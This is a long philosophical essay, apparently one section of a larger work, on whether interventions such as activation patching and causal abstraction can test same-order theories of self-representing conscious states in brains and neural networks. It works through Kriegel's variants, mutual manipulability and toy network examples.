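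Another way to avoid the exclusion argument might be to ban any list of variables that breaks independent fixability, so that M and P never appear together. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, show that the argument survives this ban. Take a permitted list that contains M and E but not P. If M causes E, we can replace M with P to get another permitted list, on which P causes E. A similar replacement shows that whatever intervenes on M also causes P. The intervention therefore reaches E by a route that doesn't go through M, which breaks condition 3, even though M and P never appear on the same list. This version of the argument doesn't need Kim's assumption that physical events always have sufficient physical causes.

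Gebharter and Sekatskaya propose weakening supervenience, so that a brain state makes some mental states more likely without determining which one occurs. In their example, M has two possible values and P has four. The probability of the first value of M is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on P. In three of the four cases either value of M is possible, so an intervention could change M while P stayed the same. This blocks the argument. But if M could then change a physical effect while the effect's sufficient physical cause stayed fixed, physical causes wouldn't fully account for physical events. Gebharter and Sekatskaya suggest either accepting this or limiting mental causes to mental effects.

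The solution doesn't transfer well to neural networks. An experimenter can copy all of a network's activations exactly. With the same weights and remaining input, the output probabilities will then be the same. If reflexive content could vary while all the activations stayed fixed, the variation wouldn't affect the output.

### Experiments on mechanisms

When something touches a Mimosa plant, its leaves fold because cells at their base release potassium ions and lose pressure, and the tissue collapses. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part's activity belongs to the mechanism behind such a behaviour. It does if intervening on the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Blocking the potassium channels might count as an intervention on the part, and touching the plant might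 count as one on the whole.

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that the touch can't be an intervention in Woodward's original sense. The folding supervenes on what the parts do, so anything that changes the folding also changes at least one part. Most philosophers in this debate also hold that the release of potassium is part of what constitutes the folding, rather than a separate cause or effect of it. The touch must therefore reach the potassium by a route that doesn't go through the folding. The same is true of anything else that folds the leaves, so every such intervention is fat-handed. Taken literally, Craver's test would then imply that no mechanism has any components.

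Woodward's revised definitions allow the touch to count as an intervention, but they also imply that the folding and the potassium release cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid this by adding the condition that if one thing causes another, an intervention must be able to change the cause strictly before the effect changes. The folding and its components overlap in time, so neither causes the other.

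That makes the theory consistent, but the evidence is still ambiguous. The folding and the potassium release might go together because one partly constitutes the other, or just because the touch causes both. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest having biologists try more and more ways of folding the leaves. If the two merely shared a cause, we would expect somebody eventually to find a way to fold the leaves without affecting the cells. If nobody ever does, this unavoidable fat-handedness is indirect evidence of constitution, because constitution explains the failure and a shared cause doesn't.

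Baumgartner and Casini argue in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* that no single experiment can show that one thing constitutes another, even in ideal conditions, because the experiment always affects both and a shared cause would explain the result. A single experiment can in principle show that one thing causes another, if everything else relevant stays fixed. Evidence for constitution comes from a long series of failed attempts to separate the two, and a later attempt could always succeed.

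They also have to exclude irrelevant parts. An accident that stops a car may dent its ashtray, but the ashtray plays no part in the car's motion. To exclude such parts, they look for the smallest set of parts such that everything that changes the car's motion also changes something in the set. This set leaves out the ashtray because the engine, transmission and wheels meet the condition without it.

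In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel doubts that scientists reason in this way. A shared cause can explain each result, so it isn't obvious why anyone should look for a further relation. Krickel also objects that treating a behaviour as one variable hides its stages. A mouse swimming through a water maze turns left, its hippocampus (a brain region involved in spatial memory) becomes active, and then it finds the platform. The turn can cause the hippocampal activity, and that activity can cause the mouse to find the platform, because these are separate events at separate times. On this view, mutual manipulability consists of ordinary causal relations between a component and earlier or later stages of the behaviour.

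Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich made a related reply in 2021. They treat experiments on wholes and parts as a way of finding components, and say that a component is whatever lies causally between a mechanism's input and its output. The potassium release is a component because it comes between the touch and the folding of the leaf. In the car, h lies between the obstacle and the brake, so it is a component of the braking mechanism. But this is true in both network A and network B, and it doesn't tell us whether h represents itself.

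Krickel's stages are more promising for a state that lasts for a while. If the state's later stage represents its earlier one, an experimenter can wait until the earlier stage is over and then edit the later one so that it misrepresents the earlier one. As with separate subspaces, one part of the state then represents another, so a same-order theorist who accepts the experiment has to accept that one temporal part representing another is enough for self-representation.

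### Can one experiment settle it?

In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel try to do without the long series of failures. They allow an intervention to be fat-handed across levels, affecting a whole, one of its parts, and a part of that part. But it may directly affect only one thing at each level below the whole, and the part and the whole must change at the same time. They call this intervention horizontally surgical and argue that a single such intervention can establish that the part is a constituent.

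Suppose a needle pricks a rat's hippocampus and simultaneously changes the spatial map the hippocampus is producing and the oxygen level in a nearby blood vessel. The oxygen level isn't a constituent of the map-making, but something at that level must be, so some other part, such as the firing of certain neurons, must have changed at the same time. Assuming that simultaneous changes can't cause each other, the needle directly changed both the oxygen level and the firing, so it wasn't horizontally surgical. The same argument works for any part that isn't a constituent. Therefore, if an intervention is horizontally surgical, the part it changes must be a constituent.

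The proof assumes that every change in the whole involves a change in some constituent at every lower level. That is reasonable for rats and for amplifiers, Baumgartner and colleagues' main example, but it means that we can't use the method to show that constitution exists in the first place. The method also needs a whole and a smaller part, and in network A the vehicle and target are both h, which isn't a smaller part of itself. If a state represents itself by means of one of its parts, a horizontally surgical edit might show that the part helps make up the state. But a gauge built into a machine also helps make up the machine, so we would still need another reason to think that the part represents the whole.

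### Could failure to separate them show that they are one?

The reasoning about the Mimosa suggests that a same-order theorist could treat the confound as evidence. If every attempt to change a state without changing its target fails, perhaps that is because the state is its own target. Baumgartner and Casini mention a precedent in Robert Causey, who held that identity is the explanation left when every causal explanation of a perfect correlation has failed.

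How strongly failed edits support inseparability depends on how likely the failures would be if the two things were separable. Suppose we start with even odds that they are separable, and that each new editing method would have an independent one in five chance of separating them if they were. Ten different methods would then all fail with probability 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 0.11, if the two were separable, and with probability 1 if they weren't. Ten such failures would move the odds from even to about 9 to 1 in favour of inseparability. But if all ten edits used the same method, they might all fail for the same reason. Ten failures would then be hardly stronger evidence than one, which moves the odds only to 1.25 to 1.

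The edits might fail for several other reasons. The method might be too crude and spread to neighbouring activations. Training might have given two separate states so many common causes that ordinary inputs always change them together. Or the network might correct the mismatch before it is measured, as the Othello model tended to. A separate monitor that updated quickly enough would look inseparable from the state it monitored. Finer edits, or repeating the edit at each layer as Li and colleagues did, would help rule out these explanations.

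Even if two things really are inseparable, they may not be identical, because one might constitute the other or supervene on it. In the Mimosa example, the leaves can't fold without a change in the cells, but a small change in the cells might not move the leaves. If two descriptions pick out the same property, neither can change without the other. So an edit that changed a state's activations but not the property the state was supposed to represent would rule out property identity, although the state could still be representing itself.

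The experimenter also needs separate ways of measuring the two things for any of this to be evidence. Anyone can see a leaf fold without measuring its potassium, so finding that one never changes without the other is informative. But if the experimenter reads both the vehicle and the target off the value of h, the two readings will agree whatever the network is like.

Every state is inseparable from itself, but most states don't represent themselves, so inseparability alone isn't evidence of self-representation. It can become relevant only once there is independent evidence that something in the network represents the state. The representation could then be a second state, as higher-order theories say, or the state itself, as same-order theories say. If varied methods, with separate measurements, repeatedly failed to separate the state from its representation, that would be some evidence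 for the same-order view.

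## Does every kind of self-representation face the problem?

In network A, a single number represents itself, which is the worst case for an experimenter. Many same-order theorists propose a more complicated structure, with parts that an experimenter might be able to change one at a time. Kriegel lists eleven versions of the view, labelled SOMT1 to SOMT11 (for Same-Order Monitoring Theory). They all hold that a conscious state and the awareness of it are connected by their nature, whereas on standard higher-order theories either could occur without the other. Some of the eleven just say that one or another of the rest is true, but six give an experimenter different things to patch.

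To compare the six, suppose the car's state now consists of two activations, w and s. The value of w rises as an obstacle gets nearer, and the car brakes when w is above 0.5. Normally s equals w, and it controls only the display. Both are currently 0.4.

### From identity to parts

On SOMT1, the state is identical with its own representation, so the pair of activations is a single vehicle that represents its own values, whatever they are. The confound is total because patching w or s only produces a different state that represents itself correctly.

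SOMT1 is also hard to fit with causal theories of representation. Joseph Levine, who reviewed Kriegel's later book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that on such a theory either everything represents itself or nothing does. No state causes itself, so nothing represents itself if representation always requires causation. If causation isn't required when a representation and its target are the same thing, then everything represents itself, even a doorknob. Levine allows that a theory based on what a state does might avoid this problem. But being ready to affect reports and plans is only a disposition, and Kriegel wants self-awareness to be actually present in the experience.

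On SOMT2, the representation is a proper part of the state and represents the whole. Suppose s represents the state's combined strength, w + s. Because the two activations normally match, s can do this by representing the total as twice its own value. At 0.4, it correctly represents a total of 0.8. If the experimenter raises s to 0.6, it represents a total of 1.2, but the actual total is 1.0. The state now misrepresents itself, which could never happen in network A. The confound remains in part, because the intervention also moved the target, half as far as the content.

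Raising w to 0.6 instead also brings the total to 1.0, while s still represents the total as 0.8. This produces an error without changing the part that does the representing, but it also makes the car brake, so the experimenter has disturbed the first-order role.

Kriegel's parts may not allow even this much separation, because they are logical parts rather than regions of the brain. His example is someone who is glad that the weather is nice. This person must also believe that it is nice, but the belief is built into the gladness and isn't a further mental act. We could remove the gladness and keep the belief, but not the other way round. So even if an experimenter finds two subspaces that can be swapped freely, they may not be parts of the mental state in Kriegel's sense. The problem about causation also remains, because gladness doesn't cause the belief it contains.

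On SOMT4, one part of the state represents another, and here s represents only w. Raising s to 0.6 while w stays at 0.4 makes s wrong about w, and the car still doesn't brake. The matching control is to raise w while holding s fixed. The confound is therefore absent, and the experiment resembles the Othello edits, with w in place of the board.

SOMT4 also allows w to cause s. Kriegel considers the objection that two logical parts of one thing can't be cause and effect, and offers a hard-boiled egg as a counterexample. The egg's hardness and its boiledness both seem to be logical parts of it, yet it is hard because it was boiled.

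SOMT4, however, barely differs from a higher-order theory. Both need a monitored state and a state that monitors it. A higher-order theorist calls the monitored state conscious, while a proponent of SOMT4 calls the two states together conscious. Kriegel concedes that this difference may be only verbal, and if it is, no patch could show which theory is right.

SOMT8 is an attempt to make the whole state the target again. In it, s represents the whole by representing w, much as a picture of the front of a house might count as a picture of the house. An experimenter can make the same patches as before. Editing s makes it wrong about w, its direct target, which doesn't change, so there is no confound for the direct content. But the edit also changes the indirect target, the whole state, because that state includes s, so the confound is partial for the indirect content.

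The indirect content also has no variable of its own. A car in which s represents only w would respond to every patch in the same way as a car in which s also represents the whole, so patching can't distinguish the two cars, just as it can't distinguish networks A and B.

It isn't clear that indirect content exists. Levine suggests that someone who sees the front of a house may have two representations, a visual one of the front and a thought about the whole house. *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness* (2014) offers counterexamples to Kriegel's underlying principle that whatever represents a tightly integrated part of an object also represents the object. But Kriegel can't easily give up indirect content. Levine points out that if nothing represents the whole state, his theory loses its main advantage over higher-order theories, which is that the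 awareness is itself something we are aware of.

### Sums and complexes

Kriegel prefers to improve SOMT4 by saying more about how the parts are joined. A mere sum exists as long as its parts do. A complex also needs its parts to be connected in a particular way, so it can cease to exist while all of them survive. In Kriegel's example, if Hawaii's government dissolved permanently, the islands would still exist but the state wouldn't. SOMT9 treats a conscious state as a mere sum of the monitoring part and the monitored part, and SOMT10 treats it as a complex.

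A connection between parts makes a complex only if the whole needs the connection in order to exist and the parts don't. The fact that s represents w doesn't qualify, because on Kriegel's view s wouldn't be the state it is if it represented something else. Kriegel also suggests that being in the same head at the same time isn't a substantive enough connection. A real psychological process has to integrate the parts.

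Kriegel argues for this requirement with a case adapted from the philosopher Charles Siewert. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and seem to see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess quite accurately what is there. We can imagine a blindsighted person who spontaneously forms judgments about what is in the blind area, and further judgments about those judgments. This person could have an unconscious perception and a second-order judgment about it. SOMT9 wrongly implies that the person has a conscious perception, because the sum of the two exists. SOMT10 doesn't imply this, because nothing has integrated the perception and the judgment.

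For an experimenter, SOMT9 is the same as SOMT4: there are two variables to patch separately and no confound. SOMT10 adds the connection between them, r. In the brain, r might be the synchronised firing of two groups of neurons, which is the mechanism Kriegel proposes, according to Levine. There is still no confound when the experimenter edits w or s and leaves r intact. Breaking r is a new kind of edit because it destroys the conscious state but leaves both activations at 0.4.

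This new edit might even help with SOMT8. In a footnote, Kriegel suggests that representing a part amounts to representing the whole only if the whole is a complex. If so, breaking r would remove the indirect content of s and leave its direct content alone, which no edit to w or s could do. But breaking r would also remove any other effects of the integration, so if behaviour changed, the experimenter still couldn't attribute the change to the loss of indirect content.

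### Weisberg's objection

The results so far suggest that patching can work only if an experimenter can change the representing part and the represented part separately, but in that case the theory looks like a higher-order theory under another name.

Weisberg (2008), in *Same old, same old*, argues more generally, without mentioning patching, that same-order theories don't escape the main problem with higher-order theories. On a higher-order theory, one state represents a tomato as red and another represents the first as an experience of red. Suppose the second state goes wrong and represents the first as an experience of green. The problem, as Kidd (2009) explains in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, is that what the experience is like would then depend only on the second state. Kidd agrees with Weisberg that the same thing can happen in Kriegel's complex.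 Putting the two representations in one complex guarantees that the second has something to represent, but not that it does so accurately.

Kriegel's later book largely accepts this consequence. According to Levine, it holds that the experience in such a case is green.

The experimenter needs a state that can be wrong about itself, even though this possibility may be bad for the same-order theory. A same-order theorist could answer Weisberg by ruling out such errors, but the experimenter could then no longer run the test.

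One way to rule out mismatches between a state and its self-representation is to have the state quote itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Vincent Picciuto on which a conscious state contains a concept such as *experience*, with the perception itself embedded in it. Replacing the words inside quotation marks changes what the sentence quotes. In the same way, patching the embedded perception from red to green would produce a state that correctly represents itself as an experience of green. The concept and the perception might occupy separate subspaces, but the experimenter couldn't create a mismatch in colour between them.

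Kidd's own solution relies on words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. The sentence "I am here now" is true whenever somebody says it, although that person could have been somewhere else. Kidd proposes that the self-representing part of a conscious state follows a similar rule and represents the qualities of whatever state accompanies it in the same complex. An ordinary description like "the experience of blue" wouldn't be reliable enough, because it might fit an experience somebody had last week.

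If every room in a house had an identical card reading "this room", swapping the kitchen and bedroom cards would change nothing, because each card would then be about its new room. Likewise, an interchange intervention on Kidd's self-representing part would be uninformative, because that part follows the same rule in every run. Patching the other part would change what the state represents about itself, but the new content would be correct. So the confound can still be total even when an experimenter can patch the vehicle's two parts separately.

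The experimenter could remove the self-representing part from the complex, but on Kidd's account it would then have no content to contribute, so it couldn't be wrong. Kidd calls the impossibility of error contingent, meaning that our laws of nature rule such errors out, so an experimenter still couldn't produce one.

A blog post, *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, replies that a higher-order theorist could adopt the same rule. A separate thought could represent whatever colour experience accompanies it, just as "here" picks out wherever the speaker is. This seems right, because Kidd's rule applies only within a complex, but nothing about words like "here" requires that restriction. If a separate state can work this way, repeatedly failing to make a state wrong about itself is weaker evidence for a same-order theory than it first appears.

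### Patching the parts separately and together

Kriegel answers the charge of relabelling by arguing that if a real process integrates the two parts, the whole state should have causal powers that a mere sum of the parts would lack. We could test for those powers. Closer To Truth's *Kriegel’s Cross-Order Self-Representation* explains that the integrated state is supposed to have a functional role that exceeds the sum of its components' roles. This view predicts that consciousness requires integration between prefrontal and sensory areas, and that neither area is enough alone.

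In a neural network, one could look for the extra causal powers with four runs. The experimenter leaves the network alone in one run, patches only w in another, patches only s in another, and patches both in the last. Suppose the output is a score for how strongly the network favours some answer. It is 10 with no patch, 14 with w patched and 12 with s patched. If the two effects simply add up, patching both should give 16. The departure from that prediction is called the interaction:

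interaction = score(both) − score(w only) − score(s only) + score(neither)

If patching both gives 25, the interaction is 25 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 9.

On Kriegel's account, w normally helps to cause s, so a patch to w may change s as well. Unless the experimenter holds s at its original value, the run with only w patched will become a version of the run with both patched.

An interaction of zero across many inputs and many kinds of output would count against SOMT10, because the whole would apparently do nothing beyond what its parts do. A large interaction would be much less informative, because two parts can interact without either representing the other. In the earlier example of a small network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are true, when both inputs are false, patching either one to true has no effect, but patching both changes the answer.

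A higher-order monitor could also produce an interaction. Suppose a separate circuit raises an alarm whenever s differs from w. Patching either activation alone sets off the alarm, but patching both to the same new value doesn't. If we score the alarm as 1 and silence as 0, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, even though w and s may be entirely distinct states.

Some interactions also come from the choice of scale. Suppose the network gives an answer with probability 0.5, and each patch alone raises this to 0.75. If the effects add, patching both should give 1.0. Suppose it gives 0.9 instead, an interaction of −0.1. Each patch alone raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, and the two together raise them to 9:1. Each patch triples the odds, so there is no interaction on a log-odds scale.

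Even a genuine, stable interaction wouldn't show that one part represents the other. Kriegel models integration on the way the brain binds a colour and a shape into a perception of a red square. The bound representations may well have effects that they wouldn't have separately, but the representation of red isn't about the representation of square.

Integration might not make a state conscious either. Kidd discusses an example that Weisberg uses against Robert Van Gulick, another philosopher who explains consciousness by integration. Someone is jealous but completely unaware of it. The jealousy affects their moods, judgments, speech and heart rate, and their behaviour towards other people feeds back into it. It is about as well integrated as a mental state could be, but it still seems unconscious.

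A more direct test of SOMT10 would break r while holding w and s fixed. If behaviour changed, the connection would have an effect that the parts don't have by themselves. This would support a complex over a mere sum, but it wouldn't show what the complex represents, since breaking the connection between a colour and a shape might have a similar effect.

### One state or several?

Whether there is anything to integrate depends on what counts as one state. Levine objects that Kriegel's complex is either two states or a single state without the right parts. When the brain binds red and square, two representations of possibly different things become one representation of a red square. It's hard to see how a representation of a tomato could merge in this way with a representation of that representation. There seem to be two states if each keeps its own content, even if their neurons fire together,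 and if the contents merge, the result no longer has one part that represents another.

Levine concludes that representation can't explain awareness, at least not reductively. Giustina, in *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism*, proposes to explain consciousness by acquaintance. If awareness isn't a kind of representation, it has no reflexive content for an experimenter to find.

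Levine's objection relies on a distinction between the parts of a physical state and the parts of the psychological state it realises. The physical parts correspond to psychological parts only if they have a psychological interpretation of their own. None of these philosophers applies this distinction to the layers of a neural network, but doing so makes a considerable difference to the confound.

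Suppose a state consists of a transformer's activations at one layer for one word. The layer's final activations don't cause one another, because the network computes them from earlier activations. If the whole state represents itself, this is SOMT1 and the confound is total. If w and s are separate subspaces, the experimenter can patch each of them, as in SOMT4. But then w can't cause s, and a supposed advantage of SOMT4 was that it allowed one part to cause another. The two might still correspond because earlier layers cause both, just as a falling barometer can indicate rain without the rain causing it to fall.

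We could instead count the residual stream, a word's vector followed through all the layers, as one state. Then w at layer 10 can cause s at layer 20. Kriegel holds that the monitored part helps to cause the monitoring part, but that the conscious state doesn't exist until both do. A patch to w at layer 10 would therefore come before the conscious state exists. The network would compute s from the patched value, so s and w would agree. But a patch to s at layer 20 would make s wrong about w at layer 10. An experimenter who tried only the earlier patch could easily conclude that s and w were inseparable.

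The residual stream also complicates the target, because it may carry a copy of w forward to layer 20. Patching that copy could make s wrong about the present value of w but leave it right about the value at layer 10, so the theorist would have to say which value s represents. And if Kriegel is right that spatial and temporal relations aren't enough to make a complex, w and s don't form one just by being in the same stream, which also carries plenty of unrelated information.

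If we count each step of a recurrent network as a separate state, a step that represents its own value is another case of SOMT1. If we count the whole sequence as one state, a later stage can represent an earlier stage that caused it, which is about as close as a network can come to having a state that causes itself.

Suppose each new value of h is the average of its previous value and an input of 0.8, and each stage represents the stage before it as having the same value as itself. Once the network has settled at 0.8, every stage represents its predecessor correctly. The experimenter then sets h to 0.2 for one step, and that stage misrepresents its predecessor by 0.6. The next values are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725, with errors of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. After ten steps, h is back to within 0.001 of 0.8, so an experimenter who measured only then would find almost no effect.

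Li and colleagues dealt with a similar tendency in the Othello network by repeating their edit at each layer. Doing the same here would end the error even sooner. If the experimenter holds h at 0.2, the first edited stage misrepresents the stage before it, but every later stage correctly represents its predecessor as 0.2, because the repeated edit also changes the target.

The same patch can therefore count as a test of different theories. If each layer is a separate state, changing s at layer 20 changes a state that represents another state, as in a higher-order theory. If the whole stream is one state, the same change alters a part that represents another part of that state, as in SOMT4. The network behaves the same under both descriptions, so the theorist needs to choose one before seeing the results.

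SOMT10 offers a reason for choosing, because it requires a connection, r, that the whole needs and the parts don't. But it is hard to say what r would be in a transformer. Its activations have values but no firing times, so they can't be synchronised as neurons can. If r is another activation, the experimenter can patch it. If r is the way later layers use w and s together, it depends on those layers' weights. Breaking r would then mean changing how the rest of the network uses the state without changing any of the state's activations.

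## Can causal abstraction treat what a state says about itself as a separate variable?

Some theories in the last section divide a self-representing state into two parts that an experimenter could patch separately, and others don't. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds between a simple causal model and a network when the model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. We can use it to test more exactly which kind of state a network has, by writing a simple model in which the reflexive content has its own variable and checking whether the network behaves as the model predicts.

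### A model with two variables

Let X be the nearness of an obstacle, on a scale from 0 to 1. The variable F is the state's first-order value, and R is its reflexive content, meaning the value that the state represents itself as having. The model has four equations:

F = X

R = F

action: brake if F is above 0.5

report: display R

When nobody intervenes, R equals F, so the state is always right about itself. If an experimenter sets only F to 0.2, R follows, and the car drives on and displays 0.2. Setting F to 0.2 and R to 0.9 is more informative. The model predicts that the car will drive on while displaying 0.9, and that result would show that the display depends on something the brake doesn't. Network A from the earlier example could never provide this evidence, because its single variable h controls both the brake and the display and also represents itself.

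### Why h can't be both F and R

Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* defines an alignment as a mapping from each variable of the simple model to its own group of network variables, where the groups are non-empty and don't overlap. In network A, only h lies between the obstacle and the two outputs, so if we assign h to F, nothing is left for R. The two-variable model is therefore not an abstraction of network A. A one-variable model would fit, but it wouldn't separate the state's first-order role from its reflexive content.

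Dropping the rule against overlap, so that F and R both correspond to h, would not let us intervene on them separately. On Geiger and colleagues' definition, a change to the network is the counterpart of a change to the model only if both leave open exactly the same possibilities. Setting F to 0.2 in the model leaves R free to take any value, but setting h to 0.2 in the network fixes both. The only counterpart of setting h to 0.2 is therefore setting both F and R to 0.2, and setting F and R to different values has no counterpart in the network.

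Dividing up the information in h differently wouldn't help either, because no value of h makes the car drive on while the display shows 0.9. The display shows 0.9 only when h is about 0.9, and at that value the car brakes.

A single number can encode two variables that can be changed separately. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example in which one variable with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 corresponds to two binary variables with the values (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). This counts as an abstraction under an older, looser definition by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Every intervention on the original variable sets both binary variables, but moving from 1 to 2 changes only the second. Geiger and colleagues similarly describe interventions that fix one digit of a number. If a state had the value 83, with the 8 encoding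 F and the 3 encoding R, changing it to 85 would change only R. The problem in network A is that F and R are the same property of h, so neither can be changed alone.

### Asking less of the model

One response is to restrict the interventions whose effects the model has to predict. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test. A same-order theorist might therefore leave out those that make F and R disagree, on the grounds that they can't disagree in a self-representing state.

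Interchange interventions are already restricted to values that the network takes on some input. F and R can still disagree if their values come from different inputs. Suppose that F and R have separate activations and that the obstacle can be at ten distances. There are then 100 ways to choose one source distance for F and one for R, and the two values disagree in 90 of them.

If we keep only those 10, the two-variable model passes easily, but so does a model without R in which the display reads F directly. Network A would pass too. The restriction removes every test that could show that R is a separate variable.

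Pîslar and colleagues found a similar trade-off in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could find a separate subspace for each number. Between layers 4 and 11, causal models with a variable for a partial sum, such as the first two numbers added together, were only partly accurate. By layer 11, only the causal model with a single variable for the complete sum still worked. That model was perfectly accurate at every layer, but this showed only that the chosen subspace carried enough information to determine the answer.

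They then allowed different models to apply to different inputs, and allowed some inputs to have no intermediate variable. The models with intermediate variables could be more accurate when they had to cover fewer inputs. Restricting the interventions on F and R also improves accuracy by weakening the hypothesis. But a network might have a separate R for only some inputs, so a poor average score wouldn't show that it never has one.

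### Building the link into the model

Another response keeps both variables and adds a constraint that they can't differ. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) develops a way to do this for quantities with a mathematical or definitional link, such as total cholesterol and its components. Its models have both causal equations and a list of permitted combinations of values. If the only permitted combinations are those in which R equals F, no state has F at 0.2 and R at 0.9. Any claim about what would happen in that case is then vacuously true, including both that the car would brake and that it wouldn't.

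Even a permitted change can need an extra step. In one of their examples, a model includes the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, with the usual conversion as a constraint. The weather sets the Celsius variable to 35, so the Fahrenheit variable is 95, and a patient gets heatstroke if the Celsius variable reaches 40. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the weather still holds the Celsius variable at 35, which breaks the constraint, so the model has no solution. We first have to disconnect the Celsius variable by deleting its causal equation, so that only the constraint determines its value. It then becomes 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

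For network A, we would replace the equation R = F with a constraint. If the obstacle sets F to 0.2, we must disconnect F from the obstacle before we can set R to 0.9. F then becomes 0.9 as well, and the car brakes. This describes the confound accurately but doesn't show whether the reflexive content has any effect of its own. Beckers and colleagues note that the causal equations matter only for states that satisfy the constraints. We could therefore write the braking rule as "brake if F is above 0.5" or "brake if R is above 0.5", and every permitted intervention would have the same result under either rule.

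Disconnection is more useful when the constraint leaves some freedom. Another of their examples describes a point both by its coordinates, x and y, and by its distance and angle from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), so its distance is 5, and we want to set x to 4. We can do this in three ways:

- Holding y fixed slides the point sideways to (4, 4), at a distance of about 5.7.
- Holding the angle fixed moves it outwards to about (4, 5.3), at a distance of about 6.7.
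- Holding the distance fixed rotates it to (4, 3).

All three set x to 4 but affect everything else differently. The experimenter specifies one by choosing what to disconnect. The experimenter faces the same choice when a state has more than one activation.

### Using the sum and the difference

A state with two activations, a and b, can encode both variables. Suppose F is a + b and R is a − b. Each activation then contributes to both variables, which earlier versions of the theory couldn't handle. Geiger and colleagues deal with this by first describing the state in new coordinates, as distributed alignment search does when it rotates the activations. We can then assign one coordinate, the sum, to F and a separate one, the difference, to R.

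If both activations are in the same layer, neither variable causes the other, so the model's second equation has to become R = X. Setting F then leaves R unchanged.

Take a state of (3, 1), which has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source state, from another run, is (4, −4), with a sum of 0 and a difference of 8. To patch in only the difference, we keep the sum at 4 and solve for the activations:

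a = (4 + 8) / 2 = 6

b = (4 − 8) / 2 = −2

The patched state is (6, −2). Both activations have changed, but their sum is still 4. Patching in only the sum would instead give (1, −1), which has a sum of 0 and the original difference of 2.

Whether the first patch makes the state wrong about itself depends on what R describes. Suppose R describes the sum, with a difference below 5 representing it as above 2 and a difference above 5 representing it as below 2. The original state and the source state are both right about themselves. The patched state represents its sum as below 2, but the sum is 4. The patch has changed the record without changing its target or the first-order value, so a change in the sum can't explain any change in the display.

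Now suppose that R describes the size of the whole vector, which is the square root of a² + b². The patch changes this from √10, or about 3.2, to √40, or about 6.3. It is the same patch and the sum is still 4, but the target has doubled. The reason is that

size² = (sum² + difference²) / 2

so the size depends on the difference as well as the sum. If the display changes, the experimenter can't tell whether it was responding to the record or to the size itself. Giving F and R separate coordinates lets R change without F, but it doesn't guarantee that R can change without the thing it describes.

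The experimenter could try to hold the size fixed, as in the example of the rotating point. The squares of the sum and the difference must then add up to 20, so the difference cannot be 8. A difference of 4 is possible if the sum falls to 2, which gives (3, −1), but this changes F. The only new difference that preserves both the sum and the size is −2, which gives (1, 3).

A third activation that carries neither F nor R would allow more changes to the difference between the first two activations while keeping their sum and the state's size fixed. For example, changing the state (3, 1, 6) to (6, −2, √6) raises the difference from 2 to 8 but keeps the sum at 4 and the size at √46. This is like changing another word in a sentence to keep its length the same. The test is clean only if nothing relevant depends on the third activation. If R described every activation exactly, no such adjustment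 would be possible, because any change to the state would change what R describes.

The method therefore works best when R describes only the part of the state that carries F. This is the case in SOMT4, the version of Kriegel's same-order monitoring theory that barely differs from a higher-order theory.

### Which patches count as changing R?

Suppose an experimenter patches the difference and the car stops braking. In the two-variable model, R affects only the display, so either the model is wrong or the patch also changed F. If the experimenter only counts a patch as an intervention on R when the braking stays the same, the prediction that R doesn't affect braking can never fail.

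Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They distinguish an action, which someone carries out in the world, from an intervention, which is an operation in a model. Suppose we count an action as a given intervention if and only if it has exactly the effects the model predicts for that intervention. Then every model that fits the data from the undisturbed system will also pass every experimental test, even if its arrows point the wrong way.

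This circularity is hard to avoid, because it follows from four rules that all sound reasonable:

1. If an action has the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
4. An action that creates dependencies the model doesn't allow is not an intervention.

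Jørgensen and colleagues show that accepting all four means using the circular rule, at least for actions that have some effect, so we have to give up at least one. They consider several alternatives, such as counting only the simplest action that gives a variable the right value.

But the simplest action depends on how we measure simplicity. In one of their examples, a person chooses among six places, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the two outer places give a reward of +1 and the middle one gives −1. A model that only distinguishes left from right predicts that going left gives a reward of +1 two times out of three. This is correct if the simplest way of going left is to choose a place there at random, but not if it is to walk to the nearest place, the middle one. Setting R is ambiguous in the same way when one patch holds the sum fixed and another holds the size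 fixed.

Jørgensen and colleagues regard neural networks as an unusually easy case. Most uses of causal abstraction lead to a regress, because we need a more detailed model to define interventions on the simple one, and then another to define interventions on that model. In a neural network, the regress stops at the activations, because the network is itself a causal model and it is clear what setting an activation means. We therefore know that the experimenter changed (3, 1) to (6, −2), but not whether this changed only R in the two-variable model.

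Distributed alignment search can come close to the circular rule, because it selects the directions for R by how well swaps along them produce the predicted outputs. An experimenter can guard against this by choosing the directions on one set of inputs and testing them on another. Every swap along those directions should count as an intervention on R, even if the output differs from what the causal model predicts.

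### Does R represent the state?

Passing these tests would show that the network has a separate variable that behaves like R. Saying that this variable represents the state would be a further step. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues suggest that a group of activations can inherit its content from the variable it corresponds to in the simple model. Their example is a child judging whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the same way. One variable might mean "those two faces have the same expression" because it depends on the faces and helps determine the child's answer.

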